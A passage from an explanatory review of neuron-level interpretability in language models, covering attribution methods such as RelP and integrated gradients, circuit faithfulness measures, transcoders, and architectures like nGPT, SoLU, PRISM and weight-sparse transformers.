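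The SwiGLU neuron from the earlier table has a gate response of 2 and a linear response of 3. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so the activation is $2\times0.88\times3=5.28$. RelP gives each response a credit of 2.64. Plain gradients would give about 6.5 to the gate response and 5.3 to the linear response, which add up to more than twice the activation.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* proves that with these rules and a baseline of zero, credits in a Llama-style model satisfy completeness. With any other baseline, RelP still uses slopes from the original input, so the credits may not sum to the change in score. For example, if the product's baseline is $(1,1)$, the score rises by 5, from 1 to 6. RelP gives credits of 1.5 and 2, which sum to only 3.5. Integrated gradients gives 2 and 3, which sum to 5.

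RelP doesn't solve the flat example either. At $x=2$ the ReLU is off and passes no credit, so the constant 1 in the formula gets all of it.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation in general because it can assign different credits in two networks that compute the same function. Under the half rule, for example, computing $2\times3\times4$ as $(2\times3)\times4$ gives the factors credits of 6, 6 and 12, but computing it as $2\times(3\times4)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. The objection is stronger for inputs than for neurons, because neurons are part of the implementation and their credits can't be wholly independent of it.

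Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP and attribution patching predict the effects of copying activations from one prompt to another, using 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to choose between two names. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between credits and measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP did better than attribution patching across the eight models they tested, especially on feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

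They credited whole layer outputs, though, not single neurons. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for small components, whose effects are closer to linear, so RelP's advantage may be smaller for neurons. The advantage also depends on the test. On a benchmark for finding circuits in Llama 3.1, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports an average error of 0.08 for both the best variant of RelP and a plain gradient method, 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients, and 0.74 for random selection. This benchmark also uses attention heads and whole feed-forward layers rather than single neurons.

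### Shares that add up are not effects

In the product example, credits of 3 and 3 correctly add up to the score of 6, but setting either factor to zero removes all 6. Completeness constrains only the sum of the credits, whereas an effect is the difference between the actual score and the score after one change. Credits and effects agree if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron. They differ when the score contains products, or when neurons are redundant and removing one may change nothing. They also differ because RelP treats the normalisation scale and the attention weights as constants, so a neuron gets no credit for changing them.

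Methods that estimate effects directly also make errors. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, as in the flat example, where the gradient at the actual activation is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. They found it mainly in attention, where a weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes.

Gradient estimates can also be far off when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises a score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10-9.9=0.1$, a tenth of the true effect.

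The proposed remedy for cancellation blocks the backward pass through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In Pythia 12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, this greatly improved the ranking of the three neurons that the plain method had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation was the cause. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, possibly opposing indirect paths. The remedy helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

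Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients only to decide which neurons to test first, then measuring the effects of the top-ranked neurons by replacing their activations. This exposes neurons that the gradients gave too much credit, but not those they gave too little. To look for neurons with too little credit, Kramár and colleagues replace the activations of random subsets of the remaining neurons, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

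### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Credit scores can also be judged by the circuits they select. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* did this for Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". The score $m$ was the logit of the correct verb form ("have") minus that of the incorrect one ("has"). Each of the four sentence templates had 300 pairs of openings for computing credits and 40 other pairs for testing.

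The researchers kept the units with the most credit and set all others of the same kind to their average activations. They then computed two measures. Write $m(C)$ for the average score with only the circuit $C$ kept, $m(\bar C)$ with only the circuit ablated, $m(M)$ for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ with every unit ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad
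\text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness is unrelated to the property of the same name in integrated gradients. If the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0, a circuit that scores 3.6 alone has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the rest of the model scores 0.4 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

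The choice of unit made the largest difference. With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of layer output coordinates, which earlier work had used to represent neurons. The paper suggests this is because output coordinates lack the separate non-linearity that encourages features to line up with neurons.

With integrated gradients, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. RelP closed this gap, with about 200 neurons giving almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and it needed only one backward pass instead of ten. Circuits built from neuron activations were also much smaller than those built from layer outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama when the researchers computed credits without a contrasting sentence.

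The count treats a neuron at two positions as two units, and it covers only feed-forward neurons. The attention layers kept running and could respond to the output of the 200 neurons. The other neurons stayed at their average activations, so the circuit has to supply only the differences from that average. The test sentences also followed the same templates as the sentences used to select the neurons.

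Connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers credited each connection with its share of the final score and kept those with the largest shares. The best method was RelP with paths through intermediate feed-forward layers blocked, so each connection was credited only with its direct effect on the target neuron. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. The paper calls this 10% of the candidates, but it also gives the maximum as 500,000 per example, which would make the share 20%. The 100,000 connections average 100 for each of the original 1,000 neurons, far too many for a person to read.

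### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The same paper traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The researchers used RelP to divide the sum of the five highest logits among neurons, and kept the 257 neurons that received at least 0.5% of it. They then picked 23 by hand whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

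| Group | Neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

Steering multiplied a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The groups match those found in one of Anthropic's models by earlier work that used learned features.

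The "state" neurons received enough credit to be included in the circuit, and their descriptions fitted the task, but steering them did not change the top answer. Steering might still have changed that answer's probability, or other neurons might have compensated. Even so, the credit and descriptions were not enough to show that the answer depended on these neurons as a group.

The researchers also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions, reasoning that always-active neurons provide little information about a particular task. This is a sensible way to make a circuit easier to read, but it doesn't show that the model could do the task without those neurons.

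The choice of score also affects which neurons get credit. If the score is the sum of the top five logits, a neuron that raises all five equally gets credit even though it does not favour "Austin" over the other four.

The evidence is more direct for one neuron in layer 23, which received the most credit in the "say a capital" group. Its label for negative activations mentions state capitals. For most of the 50 questions in the dataset, scaling this neuron alone by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

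Credit can also reveal roles that descriptions miss. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit of the answer, they found at least one neuron whose credit separated sums ending in that digit from the rest well, sometimes almost perfectly. One neuron averaged 3.67% of the total score when the answer ended in 2 and 0.00% otherwise. These neurons' automatic descriptions mentioned numbers or dates but usually not the digit. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. They found clear cases only for 2 and 5, the factors of 10, which suggests that the search wasn't just picking up noise.

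### When credit points the wrong way

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaced the hand-picked groups with automatic ones. It groups neurons that get their activation from similar input tokens and contribute to similar outputs. In the Dallas example, zeroing most of the 64 groups barely changed the top answers, but a few groups mattered a lot. Zeroing one made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93%, and zeroing another lowered the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 53%.

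The team then studied a prompt that gets the same model to give harmful advice about taking pills. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, they correlated each group's credit with how often the harmful advice appeared, and then tested the groups by changing their activations.

| Group's label | Correlation of credit with harmful advice | Harmful advice with group zeroed (%) | With group doubled (%) |
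|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88 | 20 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12 | 90 |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0 | 38 |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0 | 52 |

Without any change, the rate was 28%. The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggested, although zeroing the first also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The other two did the opposite of what their correlations suggested. The credit of the "medication safety deflection" group was higher on prompts that led to less harmful advice, but zeroing the group eliminated harmful advice and doubling it made harmful advice more common. The credits divide the logits of the answer's first word, not the harmfulness of the answer, so they couldn't show whether a group would increase or reduce harmful advice.

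### The case for learned features

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines whether learned features are still needed if neurons give circuits that are just as small. It compares neurons with transcoders, which are sparse models trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and kept only the most active features at each position.

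Transcoders reproduced the layer's output better than neurons did. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest neurons alone did badly at both reproducing the output and preserving the model's predictions. They preserved the predictions better than transcoders only after the researchers trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output. So some of what transcoders reproduce seems to matter little for the predictions.

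Transcoders were clearly better at isolating specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 76% of cases, and the neuron's in almost none, even though the neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection. Neurons were also as interpretable as transcoder features only at their strongest activations, and less interpretable over the full range.

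With 10 to 100 active features per position, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the credit flow than neurons did, but another type of transcoder did not.

Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both input and output directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features. In late layers, they were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for around half or more of all feature activations. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the units in traced circuits for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, the share was at most a third. Circuits from the two approaches therefore agree partly because they contain the same units.

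The paper also claims that only neuron features recur when one retrains a transcoder from a different random start. Its own counts support this for small transcoders but not for large ones. With about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features. With a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring ones were. The rest might fall just short of the threshold, or they might be real structure that no single neuron carries.

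### What makes a neuron active

Attribution methods can also trace a neuron's activation back to its causes. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the texts that activated them most, and divided credit for each activation among the preceding tokens. The last eight tokens received most of the credit only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share went to earlier text. Someone who labels a neuron from the few words around its strongest activation may therefore miss much of what caused that activation.

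Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. For more than half of the predictions tested, the first-layer neuron with the most credit was at an earlier position than the prediction. Unlike direct attribution, RelP credits such neurons. But because it holds the attention weights constant, it traces the information that attention moves between positions without explaining how those weights were determined.

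Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier components a neuron depends on. A component here is an earlier neuron or one coordinate of an attention layer's internal output. If it has activation $a_s$ and value $v_s$, and the target neuron has key $k$, they score its relevance as

$$(k\cdot v_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a_s}{\sigma}\right),$$

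where $\sigma$ is the normalisation scale. A component scores highly if its value lines up with the key and its activation varies a lot. They kept the highest-scoring components, replaced the others with their averages, and checked whether they could still tell when the target neuron was active.

In most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5 0.5B, keeping 5% of the earlier components was enough to score above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. Keeping a random 25% gave only 0.70 to 0.86, so the keys respond selectively to what earlier layers write. But the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 378,000 components before it, so 5% would be almost 19,000, although only some of them are active on a given text.

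The test also took the normalisation scale from the unmodified model, so the averaged-out components still affected how the neuron's remaining inputs were scaled. When Knittel and Pfister applied the restriction to all neurons in all layers at once, errors accumulated. Choosing components separately for each neuron stopped being much better than general pruning at around 5–10% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, 15% in the larger ones and 15–25% in Qwen. They describe their sets as sufficient, not necessary, and smaller ones may exist.

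### One neuron or the whole set

Faithfulness and completeness also measure sets of neurons. Suppose three neurons add 4, 10 and −10 to a score, each adds zero on average, and nothing else affects the score.

| Neurons in the circuit | Score with only these kept | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

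Neuron 1 alone is a perfect circuit, and so are all three neurons together. Ranking neurons by the size of their credit would select neurons 2 and 3 first, although they contribute nothing as a pair. Removing just one of them changes the score by 10. A perfect result for the three-neuron circuit therefore doesn't show whether neurons 2 and 3 belong in it, or what deleting one would do.

The averages in the two measures can also hide errors. If the full scores are similar across prompts, a circuit that recovers half of the score on half the prompts and one and a half times the score on the rest has a faithfulness of 1. A neuron that matters for only one prompt may get too little average credit to enter the circuit, a limitation Kramár and colleagues note for their own measure.

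The 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement are therefore good evidence that a small set can carry the distinction between singular and plural in these sentences when the rest of the feed-forward neurons are held at their averages. They don't show that each of the 200 is needed, that no other set would do, or that a neuron's credit equals what the model would lose without it. The claim about the single neuron in layer 23 rests on changing that neuron alone. Even that experiment shows only that the neuron can control whether the model names the capital or the state, not that it stores any capital's name.

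## Models designed so that the conditions hold

Ordinary training isn't designed to produce keys of equal length, positive activations or a direct path to the output, so researchers have to measure how far a model meets each condition. They can also build a condition into a model, then check whether the matching part of the dictionary description becomes true and what drawbacks the change has.

### Keys of equal length

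In *nGPT*, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) rescaled every key and value to length 1 after each training step. They also kept the residual stream at length 1, without a learned gain. The dot product of the stream with a gate vector or a linear input vector is then the cosine of the angle between them.

In high dimensions most of these cosines are tiny, and Swish is almost a straight line near zero. nGPT therefore multiplies each gate response by $\sqrt d$ and by a learned scale for that neuron. A neuron with a scale of 2 behaves as if its gate vector were twice as long, so the learned scales can reintroduce the effect of unequal lengths. But holding the scales fixed lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that equal lengths do little harm to accuracy.

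With equal fixed scales, the largest gate response marks the gate vector closest to the stream. The largest activation still need not, because a gated neuron multiplies two responses. Here is an example with $d=1{,}024$ and all scales set to 1:

| Neuron | Cosine with gate vector | Cosine with linear input vector | Gate response | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
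| 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.11 |

Neuron 2 has the larger activation even though neuron 1 has the closer gate vector. Activations can also still be negative. However, they now have a common unit, because every value vector has length 1 and the size of an activation is the length of the neuron's contribution.

Tracing that contribution to the output is harder than in an ordinary model. nGPT normalises the layer's output to get $h_M$, mixes it with the stream $h$, and normalises the result:

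$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\alpha\,(h_M-h)\big).$$

In a model with a billion parameters, the learned step size $\alpha$ averaged 0.32 for feed-forward layers. Direct attribution would require holding two scales fixed at every layer, instead of one at the end.

The design was meant to speed up training, not to make the model easier to interpret. The billion-parameter model needed 20,000 steps to reach a loss that an ordinary model reached after 200,000, although each step took 80% longer. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with another kind of sequence layer. Loshchilov and colleagues examined the lengths of embeddings and the numerical properties of weight matrices, but not which texts activate the neurons, so their results don't show whether equal lengths turned any neurons into prototypes.

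### Competition between neurons

In a softmax memory, a strong match reduces the weight of all the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, brought this competition into the feed-forward layer in the hope that each neuron would respond to only one thing. Their activation function, SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)=z\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(z).$$

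Pre-activations of $(4,0,0,0)$ stay almost unchanged, while those of $(1,1,1,1)$ shrink to a quarter of their size. The function therefore favours features that align with a single neuron.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function removed this penalty in models with up to 50 billion parameters, but it also undid part of the competition. Softmax divides every neuron's number by the same sum, and LayerNorm ignores any common factor, so

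$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(z))=\mathrm{LN}(z\,e^{z}).$$

For example, SoLU turns $(1,1,0,0)$ into about $(0.37,\,0.37,\,0,\,0)$ and $(4,4,0,0)$ into about $(1.96,\,1.96,\,0,\,0)$. LayerNorm, before any learned gain or bias, turns both into $(1,1,-1,-1)$. A pattern that looks suppressed after SoLU can reach the value vectors at full strength, and neurons that looked inactive after SoLU now subtract their value vectors. The steep growth of $z\,e^z$ remains, and steep growth favoured prototypes in Krotov and Hopfield's networks.

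To test whether neurons in SoLU models were easier to interpret, members of the team judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which were which. A neuron passed if, after a minute or two, one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. With 64 layers, the rates were 42% and 33%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU had a pass rate about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole gain.

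The change that produced this gain may also have hidden other features. One researcher sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is what one would expect if features spread over many neurons passed through SoLU as small activations and LayerNorm then enlarged them. Elhage and colleagues later warned that they had become more pessimistic about their pass rate because it covers only strong activations. It may be especially unreliable for a design that tends to make strong activations look easy to interpret.

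### Prototypes at the output

PRISM imposes several conditions at once, but only after the last layer. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, left the transformer itself unchanged and added a bank of up to 16,384 learned prototype vectors $p_i$. At each position, the model computes the cosine between the final hidden state $z$ and every prototype, sets negative cosines to zero, and keeps the $k$ largest as activations $a_i$. Whatever the active prototypes fail to reconstruct is the remainder $r$. With $W$ for the unembedding, the logits are

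$$Wz=Wr+\sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i),\qquad r=z-\sum_i a_ip_i .$$

| Design choice | Condition it supplies |
|---|---|
| Cosine instead of dot product | The strongest activation marks the prototype closest in angle |
| No negative activations | A prototype can only add its vector |
| Only the top $k$ count | Prototypes compete to be active |
| Placement after the last layer | Only the unembedding lies between a prototype and the logits |
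| Extra training losses | Each prototype lies near hidden states that occur on real text |

In an earlier post on *PRISM* (2025), Ley and Adebayo say they ruled out negative activations so that every explanation takes the form "this looks like that". But an active prototype can still lower a token's logit, because the token's entry in $Wp_i$ can be negative. Prototypes can also differ in length, so the closest one doesn't necessarily contribute the most.

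The split of the logits is an identity, like the weighted sum in a feed-forward layer. The remainder $r$ makes up any difference, so the model computes $Wz$ whatever the prototypes are. Deleting a prototype and recomputing $r$ would leave the logits unchanged. The prototypes affect ordinary predictions only through training, which rewards small remainders and pulls prototypes and hidden states together.

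The pull from the clustering losses is essential. Ley and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on simple children's stories, with 1,024 prototypes and 16 active at a time. They measured the highest activation each prototype reached on validation text, averaged across prototypes. Without the clustering losses, the average was 0.18, even though the model still used cosines, non-negative activations, competition and a direct path to the output. With them, it was 0.99, and the model's loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. A prototype that never enters the top 16 counts as zero, so unused prototypes may explain part of the low figure. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the top prototype favoured "cake" and "pastry" in the model trained with clustering, and "tiger" and "gorilla" in the model trained without it.

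Even with clustering, many prototypes must be quite general. Only 27% of random token pairs shared no active prototype, up from 7% without clustering. If the model used all 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently, the figure would be about 78%.

The larger models show what the extra losses cost. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks after training on 10 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Training text | Ordinary model (%) | PRISM (%) |
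|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | FineWeb-Edu | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| 350 million | FineWeb-Edu | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760 million | FineWeb-Edu | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion | Nemotron | 49.67 | 47.32 |

PRISM tied with the ordinary model at 1.6 billion parameters, but that run used more prototypes and a smaller $k$ than the smaller models, so the tie isn't clear evidence that PRISM's disadvantage disappears with size. The run also had a higher perplexity than the ordinary model, 15.96 against 15.24. On the Nemotron data, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match what the ordinary model achieved with 10 billion.

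In the 124-million-parameter model, PRISM ranked training examples by their influence on an output 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, an established method that estimates influence from gradients. Most of the speedup comes from storing in advance the few prototypes active at each training position. Without this, PRISM was only about twice as fast. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but neither is a ground truth. PRISM's scores reflect only how an example would change the prototypes, not how it shaped the layers that determine which prototypes are active.

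The prototypes also give some control over the output. Ley and colleagues used a keyword list to pick 86 prototypes (out of 16,384) whose token scores suggested sexual content, then subtracted five times their contributions during generation. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating a language model gave for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its rating for text quality changed by less than 0.01. This intervention reverses the contributions instead of removing them, as multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 does. It therefore doesn't show that the content depends on these prototypes, and it doesn't isolate the effect of any single one.

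### Prototypes in place of attention

Despite its name, the Prototype Transformer has an ordinary SwiGLU feed-forward layer. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced attention instead. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype has a channel that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. A token with input $x$ writes to channel $k$ with weight

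$$\mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{x\cdot P_k}{\tau}\right),$$

where $P_k$ is the prototype and $\tau$ a learned constant. Later tokens read from the channels using similar weights. The softmax supplies competition and positive weights, but the scores are dot products, so a longer prototype can still beat a closer one.

Changing a single prototype had fairly specific effects. Disrupting one in layer 9 that responded to female-related text lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6% in the most affected test sentence and by 3.1% on average. Disrupting a male-related prototype raised that probability by up to 17%, and disrupting a control prototype had a negligible effect. A language model counted an average of 3.9 distinct themes in each prototype's ten most activating texts, compared with 5.0 for attention heads in an ordinary model and 4.3 for the better of two sets of autoencoder features.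 Some mixing of themes is hard to avoid with only 32 channels per layer for all kinds of text. The larger of the tested models had a perplexity of 29.5, against 25.8 for a similar model with attention.

### Few connections per neuron

To address the mixing of many contributions, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

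For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

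The quotation-mark circuit used two neurons in the first feed-forward layer. One was positive after either kind of opening quote and determined where a later attention head attended. The other was positive after a double quote and negative after a single one, and the head copied this signal to the end of the string. So even in this readable circuit, the second neuron's label has to cover both positive and negative activations.

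These neurons are better described as features than as prototypes, since each responds to one property of the input and ignores the rest. Some units still had several meanings on general code, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that such models will never be as efficient.

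### What carries over to ordinary models

If a readable model predicts as well as an ordinary one, that isn't evidence that the ordinary one works the same way. The PRISM experiments tested this by adding prototypes to a trained ordinary model. The best version reached a loss of 1.249, about the same as a PRISM model trained from scratch, but its prototypes' average highest activation was only 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the PRISM model. The ordinary model's final hidden states could support a sparse description, but they gathered much less closely around prototypes.

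*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

Some mechanisms in sparse models seem to carry over to ordinary ones. One sparse circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that ordinary models use a similar average, but not that they store it in single neurons.

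The same researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The method had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The translated change is a direction in the ordinary model's residual stream, so it can control the behaviour even if no single neuron there represents the type of quote.
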